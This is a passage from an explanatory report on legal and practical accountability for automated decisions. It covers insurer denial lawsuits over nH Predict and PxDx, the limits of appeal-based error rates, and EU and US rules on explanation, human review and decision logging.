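The best-documented dispute about such a reviewer concerns Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.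 In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that his records show the fractures, that he had physical therapy in July 2022, and that it did not cover his care after the denial. It denies nearly everything the plaintiffs say about its methods.

The software in the case is nH Predict, from naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth acquired in 2020. naviHealth both develops the software and employs the people who use it to review nursing home stays, for UnitedHealthcare and for other insurers. According to The Hospitalist's summary of the complaint, the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation with a database of six million patients and produces an ideal length of stay and a target discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*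 (2026) gives a longer list of outputs, including the functional gains to expect, the help the patient will need at home, the risk of a return to hospital, the amount of therapy, the length of stay, and where similar patients went afterwards.

Both sides agree that the model predicts a length of stay, but they disagree about what naviHealth does with the prediction. The plaintiffs allege that it takes the place of doctors. The company has said since 2023, in a statement reprinted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), that it does not use the tool to decide coverage and that the tool is "a guide" for families and care providers. According to the company's 2026 memorandum, care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve a stay but not deny one, and they refer doubtful cases to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying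 on nH Predict.

Reporting by the health news site STAT suggests the opposite. Internal documents required case managers to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days in 2022 and within 1 per cent in 2023, and those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal, according to Ars Technica's account of STAT's findings. One case manager said she lost her job for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. STAT's summary, in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, calls it an overall target, which suggests that it applied to totals instead of to each patient. Even so, it leaves little room. If a case manager's patients have projected stays totalling 500 days, 1 per cent is five days, so one patient who needs an extra six days would put the case manager outside the target unless another patient goes home early.

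Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, also obtained the records of a patient named Walter. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted stay of 16.6 days when arguing that she no longer qualified. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that medical directors do not rely on the model. But it is only one case, and her insurer was Security Health Plan, not UnitedHealthcare. A doctor may also cite an estimate without relying on it.

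The company's account and STAT's could both be largely right. The company says coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they check whether a patient still needs the stay, although they may choose other dates. At each check, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers it to a medical director. The prediction can therefore influence when a patient's cover comes into question even if the doctor who signs the denial never looks at it, and a coordinator with a 1 per cent target has a reason to refer. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a medical director would receive about 16, or one every 26 minutes of a seven-hour day. If each referred three, a director would receive one every nine minutes. The memorandum's account of the procedure does not give the actual number of referrals, which would help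 a court judge how thorough the reviews can be.

### The claim that survived

In February 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, because the federal Medicare Act overrides most state law on Medicare Advantage plans. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, and the court can ask whether the company kept that promise without deciding what Medicare should cover.

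At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how naviHealth used the model. The court made the same assumption when it let the plaintiffs sue, though none had completed the four-level appeals process that patients normally have to finish first. They alleged that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the last level. UnitedHealth denies this too.

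The remaining case is about who made the decision, and it need not settle whether the decision was medically right. A patient might have a claim if software ended their stay, even on a sensible day, but would have no claim of this kind if a doctor who had never seen nH Predict ended it too early. One measure of damages in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) is the amount by which members overpaid for plans that, the plaintiffs allege, did not provide the promised review. That measure would not require proof that any single denial was wrong.

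UnitedHealth wants to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence. The doctrine generally stops courts from awarding damages when doing so would mean second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the company to add this defence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026), but it has not ruled on whether the defence succeeds.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

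The two sides also disagreed over the plaintiffs' requests for documents. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota considered these requests one by one in its *Order* (2026) of 9 March.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors, who built it, and documents that analyse it | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
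| Review of nursing home stays | Policies, procedures and training since January 2017 | Policies at types of facility where naviHealth does not use the model |
| Staff | Evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and on projected savings | The group's general value, revenue and profits |
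| Oversight | Records and members of its internal AI Review Board, and government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
| Individual denials | Names of the staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | Names for the whole proposed class, which would run to thousands |

The right-hand column follows from the surviving claim, which concerns whether doctors made the decisions. The court saw no need for the source code to answer that question. The plaintiffs can find out what targets coordinators had and what happened to those who missed them, but they cannot run nH Predict on old cases to see how often it was wrong. They may still learn something about its accuracy if the company ever tested it, because the order covers documents that analyse the model.

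The court cited a Senate subcommittee's October 2024 staff report to explain why the search had to go back to 2017. It described the report as confirming that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but it cannot show how much the predictions contributed, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures along with the model.

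InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth received an extension to 29 April after saying it could not collect nearly nine years of records within the 21 days allowed. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the magistrate judge handling the case, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. The September ruling has already moved one earlier deadline by a month, and others may follow. In a similar case against Humana, a federal judge in Kentucky also let contract-based claims go ahead, according to Mealey's' *Judge* (2025). Neither ruling decides whether software replaced a doctor.

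### Cigna's PxDx

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system is about whether doctors reviewed claims at all. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. Claims that do not match go to a doctor for denial. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint against Cigna alleges that its doctors could deny claims in batches at about one a second. The news organisation ProPublica had reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

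Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that nobody is refused care because it checks claims only after treatment. If the 1.2-second figure is right, the doctor's approval was not an individual review, whatever the software is called, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly. The denials could still have been correct. A rule against paying for a test that has no use in a given illness could be right every time, and in that case the people to question would be those who wrote the list of diagnoses.

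No trial has tested the allegation. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). The court's April *Minute Order* (2026) had set deadlines of 15 October for that request and 23 December for Cigna's response. Since the request came after the original deadline, the later dates may have moved as well.

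### Testing the "90 per cent error rate"

News reports and social media posts often repeat that nH Predict has an error rate of 90 per cent. The figure comes from the Lokken complaint, which alleges that patients win more than 90 per cent of their appeals against denials. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and adds in its answer that the figure seems to relate to data from the whole Medicare Advantage market, not just its own plans.

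Even if the allegation is accurate, it describes only the denials that somebody contested. The complaint puts that share at 0.2 per cent. Out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. The other 99,800 could all have been right or all have been wrong. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal and *r* is the share of appeals they win, and if we count every successful appeal as an error and every failed one as a correct denial, then:

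lowest possible error rate = *a* × *r*

highest possible error rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

The Medicare Advantage figures for 2023 give a somewhat narrower range, because more people appealed.

| | Lokken complaint | All Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Denials appealed | 0.2% | about 12% |
| Appeals won | 90% | 81.7% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | 9.8% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | 97.8% |

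There is little reason to narrow the range by assuming that contested denials resemble the others. A family is more likely to appeal if the treating doctor thinks the denial is absurd and offers to write a letter, or if a lot of money is at stake. That would make contested denials wrong more often than average. The bias could also run the other way. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth counts on patients who are too ill, too poor or too confused to appeal, and some of the people with the best cases may be among them. If 20 per cent of the uncontested denials in 2023 were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 27 per cent, and if 60 per cent were wrong, about 63 per cent.

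A successful appeal does not necessarily mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent in a missing test result, or the patient may have got worse. A second reviewer may have taken a different view of a borderline case, or the insurer may have paid because fighting the appeal would cost more than the claim. The 81.7 per cent also includes appeals that patients won only in part. If a quarter of the successful appeals in 2023 depended on new documents, excluding them would lower the lowest possible error rate from 9.8 to about 7.4 per cent. Whether to subtract those appeals depends on what we mean by an error. The insurer may have judged correctly on the file it had even though the patient needed the care all along, much as the hip patient's steroids were real although the hospital's model had no record of them.

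nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, so its error is the difference between that estimate and the days the patient turns out to need. Measuring that error requires data on everyone the model scores, including patients who were never denied coverage. The reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it does not measure the model's accuracy. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites a federal investigation in which about 95 per cent of appeals over denied nursing home stays succeeded, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had handled the request. If other companies' denials were overturned nearly as often, most of the problem may lie in how insurers treat such stays, whether or not they use this model.

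Many people lose cover they could have had. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed 12 per cent of those denials and won 81.7 per cent of the appeals, or about 314,000. The other 2.8 million or so denials went uncontested. Having independent doctors review a few hundred of these, chosen at random, would tell us more about the error rate than another 300,000 appeals.

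### Laws that require a clinician

Legislators have mostly responded by requiring a human decision. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review a denial before the plan issues it. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance saying that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end a patient's care on the prediction alone.

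California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that judgement for a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional. Plans also may not use a tool that relies solely on data about groups of patients. Texas went further in 2025 and barred automated systems from making denials, even in part. Arizona passed a law the same year that requires a medical director to review each denial personally, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

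These laws would clearly prohibit a system that issued denials with no clinician involved. They are less clear about the arrangement UnitedHealth describes, in which a doctor signs every denial but a prediction helps decide when the doctor is asked. It is debatable whether that prediction "partly" makes the denial. A target for the coordinators would also be hard to catch, because it applies to staff who have no power to deny anything. Mello and colleagues point out that the federal standards do not require plans to have any process for ensuring compliance.

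The state laws also do not cover many of the patients in the court cases. The Medicare Act overrode most of the Lokken plaintiffs' state-law claims, and it would probably also override state rules on how Medicare Advantage plans review stays. A California patient with a commercial plan may therefore lose the protection of SB 1120 on joining Medicare Advantage at 65.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has used prior authorization sparingly. It handled fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers handled nearly 50 million. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year pilot in six states. Technology companies use AI and other software to check requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted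 nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

CMS pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert. Critics object most to this arrangement, and medical groups and members of Congress have argued that it rewards companies for refusing care. CMS has added several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review a request before the company can refuse it. The pilot excludes emergency care and treatment that would be dangerous to delay. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and CMS adjusts the companies' pay based on the quality of their work.

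Uncontested refusals are especially important because the payment rule gives the company a share of the savings on them even when they are wrong. Suppose a company refuses 100 requests and 30 of the refusals are wrong. If doctors contested refusals only as often as Medicare Advantage patients appealed in 2023, about 26 of the 30 would stand, and the company would be paid for them just as it is for the 70 correct ones. Doctors may well contest more often in WISeR, because resubmitting a form is easier than appealing, but those with the least time will contest the fewest. CMS could not identify the 26 from the money saved or the share of refusals reversed. It could find such errors by having independent clinicians recheck a sample of the refusals that nobody resubmitted, and could then take back the payment for those that were wrong.

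## Notice, reasons and appeal for the people affected

Patients contested only about one in eight Medicare Advantage denials in 2023. People find it hard to contest a decision when they don't know that a model contributed to it, what information the model used, or who could change the result. The hypothetical case of a delivery driver shows how much a person may need to be told.

A delivery company suspends a driver's account and notifies him through its app, giving the reason as "unusual activity". A model has scored his risk of fraud, such as keeping parcels and reporting them as delivered. The company might owe him four things.

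Notice would tell the driver that software flagged his account, what the software looks for, and whether a person took part in the decision. Without it, he may assume that a customer complained and try to work out who. The reasons would cover what the company thinks he did, on which dates, why it regards this as a sign of fraud, and why it suspended him instead of calling him. Reconsideration means that someone with the power to reopen the account hears his side and looks at the evidence again. That person should preferably not be the one who approved the suspension, and should act quickly, because the driver earns nothing in the meantime. Correction means fixing the data. If the company had recorded another driver's lost parcel under his name, it would move the entry and recalculate his score.

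A company can provide one of these without the others. A sympathetic employee might reopen the driver's account without correcting the misfiled parcel record, and the model could flag the driver again the next day. Correction would have been the most useful of these to the hip patient, because the doctor might not have prescribed antibiotics if her record had included her steroids.

### Two ways to explain a score

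Suppose the platform's model is a simple sum of three things it counts each month:

score = 6 + 3 × (gaps in the GPS signal) + 5 × (missing-parcel complaints) + 3 × (phones used to sign in)

The driver had 12 gaps, 4 complaints and 2 phones, so his score was 6 + 36 + 20 + 6 = 68, above the threshold of 60.

Feature attribution is a kind of explanation that divides the score among the inputs. It needs a baseline because it measures how much each input raised this driver's score compared with someone else's. The table compares him first with the average driver on the platform and then with the average driver in his own district, an old town with many underground car parks where phones lose their signal.

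| | This driver | Platform average | Contribution | District average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS gaps | 12 | 2 | +30 | 11 | +3 |
| Complaints | 4 | 1 | +15 | 1 | +15 |
| Phones | 2 | 1 | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| Score | 68 | 20 | +48 | 47 | +21 |

GPS gaps are by far the largest contribution when he is compared with the whole platform, but they hardly matter when he is compared with his neighbours, where the complaints matter instead. Both columns are correct, but they use different baselines. Most real models are not simple sums, so attribution methods have to estimate each input's share, often by averaging how much it changes the result across many combinations of the other inputs. These methods still need a baseline, and whoever sets up the software chooses it.

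A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. The driver would have stayed at or below 60 with nine gaps instead of twelve (a score of 59), or with two complaints instead of four (58). Using only one phone would not have been enough. Counterfactuals are short, and a company can give one without publishing its model. But there are usually several, and the company can choose which to give. For example, it could mention only the complaints to avoid discussing its GPS data.

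Either explanation could be accurate and still fail to justify the suspension, because both describe only how the model got from the data to 68. An explanation could be just as accurate for a model that scored drivers by the last digit of their telephone number. To justify the decision, the company would have to show that GPS gaps are evidence of fraud, even in a district full of underground car parks, that the four complaints were about him, and that the suspicion was strong enough to stop his income before anybody had spoken to him. Like the explanations shown to reviewers, neither mentions what the model had no data on, which here is the car parks.

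Such explanations are still useful to the driver. If he knows that GPS gaps counted against him, he can send a list of the car parks where they occurred. Companies object that a thief could use the same information to keep his gaps below the threshold. That is a reasonable objection to disclosing exact weights and thresholds, but a poor reason to hide which deliveries the company is asking about.

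### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right to get a copy of their data and have errors corrected or gaps filled. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, put their own case and contest the result. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data. Under Article 15, people subject to solely automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

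Much therefore depends on the word "solely". A company could employ someone to press "accept" and argue that Article 22 no longer applies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that loophole in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores, had given a bank a woman's score, and the bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court held that computing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise be left with a gap in protection, because the bank does not know how SCHUFA computed the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

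The ruling matters wherever one company develops a model and another acts on its output. If the driver's platform buys its fraud scores from a developer and suspends nearly everyone above 60, the developer may owe him an explanation as well. European patients could make a similar argument about an insurer whose staff had to keep nursing home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. The argument is harder to make for a sepsis alert, because a doctor who examines the patient before prescribing is not drawing strongly on the score in the same way, even if the doctor usually agrees with it.

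In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what a reviewer must do for a decision to count as human. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had sued Uber, whose European headquarters are in Amsterdam, after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees in its risk team had reviewed each case. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what the employees knew or how they were qualified to judge, and the drivers had had no chance to speak to them. The court concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the logic behind them.

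This puts the burden where Green wanted it, since the company has to show that its review is real. Oddly, it also means that if Uber had reviewed the cases properly, Article 22 would not have applied, and the drivers would have lost their claim to an explanation under that rule. Someone whose case was carefully decided by a human relying partly on a model can therefore be entitled to less information about the model than someone the software suspended unaided.

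### What the company must explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what the explanation must contain in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not follow either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

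That is a counterfactual, so the platform might satisfy the ruling by telling the driver about the nine GPS gaps. He would then know what to contest, but not whether such gaps are related to fraud.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or a data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola had also claimed trade secrets in the Amsterdam cases. The appeal court found this objection disproportionate, given what was at stake for the drivers, and ordered Ola to explain how it used its "fraud probability scores" and its profiles of drivers' earnings. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court found that Uber, even after being ordered to explain, had still not told two drivers enough, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalty payments.

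Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly corrects the odd effect of the word "solely". It gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a human makes the final decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the "main elements of the decision", which comes closer to a justification than information about a model's logic does. However, the right applies only to uses on one particular list in the act. The list includes software that manages workers or helps to end their contracts, so it would cover the driver and probably the warehouse transfers. It also includes emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance. It does not include a sepsis alert on an ordinary ward, which the act regulates as part of a medical device. Nor does it include a private health insurer's decisions on claims, so the hip patient would have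 to rely on other rules.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives the suspended driver the most protection. Its rules on software cover self-employed drivers as well as employees, and decisions supported by software as well as fully automated ones. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give its reasons in writing by the day the suspension takes effect, and name a person the driver can discuss them with. If he asks for a review, the platform must give him a precise written answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or compensate him.

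Two weeks may be a long time to wait. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average for less than €4 an hour after expenses. Someone earning that little is unlikely to have enough savings to go two weeks without work.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska reported the next day, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026), that all but four had missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and says Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch. In the countries that are late, drivers generally cannot rely on the directive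 in a dispute with a private company, so they must rely on the GDPR and existing national law. The European Commission can take a late government to court, but that takes years. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million over another overdue directive.

The rules on software may also get less attention than they need. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's implementation, argues that the debate has increasingly narrowed to whether platform workers are legally employees. Employee status matters a great deal for sick pay and the minimum wage, but settling it would not by itself give a suspended driver an explanation of why the model flagged him.

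### The fine on Amazon's French warehouses

The drivers in Amsterdam had to sue, but a regulator can investigate a whole system without waiting for a worker to win a case. CNIL, the French data protection authority, did this at Amazon's warehouses in France after press reports and employee complaints. Workers there scan each item they handle, and the company uses the scans to run the warehouse. Amazon says in its public response that when orders peak, its systems can shift work between teams, so that people who normally store products help with packing. This resembles what happened to the invented worker with the injured shoulder.

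CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) sets out why it fined Amazon €32 million in December 2023. CNIL considered three indicators illegal. One registered an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another recorded pauses of ten minutes or more, and the third recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes. Workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. CNIL also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed results for 31 days, arguing that live data and weekly figures were enough for supervisors to reassign workers. Amazon also failed to give temporary workers proper notice, because until April 2020 it had not made sure they received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data.

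Amazon appealed, and in December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. The court found that the indicators served legitimate interests and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or harm their working conditions, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a bulletin of European case law. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning. The speed indicator was meant to find storage errors and did not set a pace of work. The long-pause indicator started only after ten minutes without a scan. The short-pause indicator covered only the time immediately before and after scheduled breaks, a narrower description than CNIL's. But Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days, and it did not contest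 the finding about temporary workers.

The case took six years from the first inspections to the judgment. It established what Amazon may measure and how long it may keep the results for several thousand workers at once, but not whether any transfer or appraisal based on the measurements was right. The administrative fine does not compensate the workers. Shorter storage may also make decisions harder to contest, because a worker who receives a warning for last month's packing rate needs last month's figures to dispute it.

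### California's law on automated firing

In September 2026 California enacted SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

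The employer must then give the employee a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. On request, the employer must also give a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. The law requires human review before the decision, but it does not give the employee a right to the employer's reasons, to a second review after the decision, or to correction of the data.

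The corroboration rule is also weak because it lets the reviewer rely on the data the system used, instead of personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose the invented warehouse were in California and its software recommended the warning for missing the packing target. A reviewer could check the scanner records, see that the man had packed too slowly, and confirm the warning without learning about his shoulder. The rules on corroboration and notice would not cover the transfer that caused the trouble, since it was neither discipline nor dismissal. The law also forbids employers to use an automated system to break health and safety rules, but that would help the worker only if the transfer broke one of those rules.

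Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. He objected that it would have made businesses send notices about "even the most innocuous tools", according to *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025). According to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered job assignments and independent contractors and required notice before a tool was used. The 2026 bill narrowed further on its way through the legislature. Earlier versions protected any "worker", covered the deactivation of accounts, and gave workers a copy of their data from the past twelve months. Several would also have let workers sue for damages. The final version protects employees, so a driver who works as an independent contractor would probably get nothing from it.

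The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that dismissed 200 people without corroboration would owe $100,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation. A court can also award punitive damages and legal costs. The rule on burden of proof may prove more useful than the penalty. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the law does not define "primarily", and only the employer knows how its managers work.

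### Errors that no single appeal can correct

Even if the suspended driver wins his appeal, the formula would still add three points for every GPS gap, and an average driver in his district, the old town, would start from 47 points when the platform average is 20. Three more complaints than usual are enough to suspend an average driver there, while elsewhere it takes nine. No driver could discover this from his own file, even with a good explanation of the decision.

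Critics of individual rights object that a right to appeal corrects errors one at a time, only for the people who use it, and leaves the cause in place. In the hypothetical operation with 36,500 wrong flags a year, if 12 per cent of the people affected appealed and all of them won, 32,120 wrong flags would stand. A deployer can also cite its appeals procedure as proof of fairness while leaving the model unchanged.

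The number of platform workers who wrongly lose their accounts is uncertain. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers reported that an algorithm had deactivated them. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, which would be about one in seven of everyone surveyed. Workers often cannot tell whether software or a person closed their account, so the survey is better evidence that workers were wrongly deactivated than that an algorithm was responsible.

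Individual rights are still useful, although the objection is correct about the limits of a single appeal. They protect a person's livelihood now, which improving the model next year cannot do. They also produce evidence. If fifty drivers from the old town requested their records and compared them, they would soon notice the GPS gaps. The Amsterdam claimants had support from a drivers' union and from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data.

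Collective rights would spare them that work by giving a union or another representative body its own right to information. The Platform Work Directive, for example, requires platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing these systems or substantially changing them. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate with the representatives how the systems' decisions affect people. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, they must change the system or stop using it where necessary. A representative who saw suspension rates by district could raise the problem of the old town even if no driver had appealed.

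A 2020 court ruling in Bologna, which Simet and Bacciarelli also discuss, shows that a collective claim can succeed. Unions challenged the food delivery company Deliveroo over a ranking that lowered riders' scores if they failed to cancel a booked shift in good time, whether they had overslept, fallen ill or gone on strike. The court found this discriminatory, and the unions did not have to identify a particular rider who had lost work, because the fault lay in the rule itself.

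The directive was due so recently that there has been little time to find out whether consultation works day to day, and one successful lawsuit does not show that it does. Bovens's distinction also applies to workers' representatives. If a platform only consults them, it can ignore their advice. They become a forum only if they can demand an answer and go to a regulator or court when it is unsatisfactory. They also need someone who can interpret the figures, and the directive requires platforms with more than 250 workers in a country to pay the reasonable cost of an expert. Representatives may also have interests of their own. A union whose members mostly drive in the suburbs might not use its influence to address problems in the old town. Under SB 947, a Californian union can waive the new protections in a collective agreement, provided that the agreement contains some protection from algorithmic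 management.

Patients are less able than drivers to challenge decisions collectively. They do not share a workplace, most are patients only briefly, and nobody has to consult them before a hospital changes a threshold or an insurer buys a prediction tool. The GDPR lets non-profit bodies bring complaints for people who authorise them, and American patients can try to bring a class action, as the Lokken plaintiffs are doing. Patients can use either route only after a number of them have suspected that the same thing happened to them.

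## Records that let a decision be reconstructed

By the time the hip patient complains, ten days have passed and the junior doctor has answered many other alerts. The developer may have updated the model, and the managers may have changed the threshold. The complaints office can find out what happened that night only if the hospital kept a decision log, a record of what the system recommended, what the operator did, and when.

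### What a decision log must hold

The table shows an invented log entry for her case. For each field, the last column gives a question that the office could not answer if the hospital had left that field out.

| Field | Entry | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as seen at the time | Pulse 112, high white-cell count, no steroids listed | Did the model have the steroids? |
| Model version | 4.1 | Would the same model give this score again? |
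| Threshold | 0.60 | Why did this score trigger an alert? |
| Score | 0.62 | How close was she to getting no alert? |
| Recommendation | Antibiotics within the hour | Did the doctor follow the software or depart from it? |
| What the screen showed | Alert text and an "accept" button | Did anyone warn the doctor about missing data? |
| Operator | Junior doctor, three wards | Whom can the office ask? |
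| Time spent | 35 seconds | Could he have checked anything first? |
| Action | Accepted 02:14, antibiotics ordered 02:16 | Did the order come before or after the alert? |
| Reason for override | Blank | If he had refused, what did he know that the model did not? |
| Later outcome | No infection found, bowel infection on day ten | Was the alert wrong? |

With the full entry, the office can see that the model computed 0.62 from data without the steroids, that the alert did not mention the gap, and that the doctor accepted it after 35 seconds. The office then knows that the managers must explain the threshold and the lack of a link to family doctors, the developer must explain the wording of the alert, and the doctor must explain why he did not ask about her tablets.

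Input data are easy to lose because a hospital may assume that the patient's record already contains them. Suppose a doctor uses a model to help assess a patient at 02:14, and two days later a nurse telephones the family doctor and adds the patient's steroids to the record. If the log only points to the record, it will look as though this information was available to the model and the hospital doctor that night. The log therefore needs its own copy of the input values as they stood at 02:14.

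Settings change too. If the managers have since raised the threshold to 0.65 and the hospital stores only current settings, the office will not be able to explain why she got an alert with a score of 0.62. The version number is useful only if the developer has kept that version. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that companies keep changing language-model systems after release, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later.

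The recorded time and reason can be misleading. The doctor may have read the patient's chart before he opened the alert, or spent the 35 seconds on the phone about someone else. And if the software requires a typed reason for an override but not for an acceptance, accepting is quicker. The hospital could also ask for a reason in a random sample of acceptances.

Recording the recommendation separately from the action can be informative even without the other fields. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from the Medicare pilot WISeR that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. In Texas the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the total to 84 per cent. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the software had not. Records of the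 final decisions alone would have shown only the 84 per cent. The clinicians' approvals don't give an error rate for the software, because it may have been right to refer doubtful requests to them.

An entry like the hip patient's still omits why the managers chose 0.60 and why one doctor had three wards. Chaturvedi and colleagues, writing about software that checks language models' answers for false statements, treat choosing a threshold as an accountability decision and want an explicit record of the justification. A hospital could keep a second log for settings and staffing, with the name of whoever approved each change. The hospital also has to store scores below the threshold, or it will have no record of a patient with sepsis who scored 0.58.

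The worker with the injured shoulder will want to know why the software picked him, so the warehouse's entry should also list the other workers who could have been moved and their scanning speeds. It should record whether the supervisor could have refused the transfer. Somebody also has to link the transfer to the warning for slow packing, which the company probably keeps in a separate disciplinary file.

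### Tamper-evident logging

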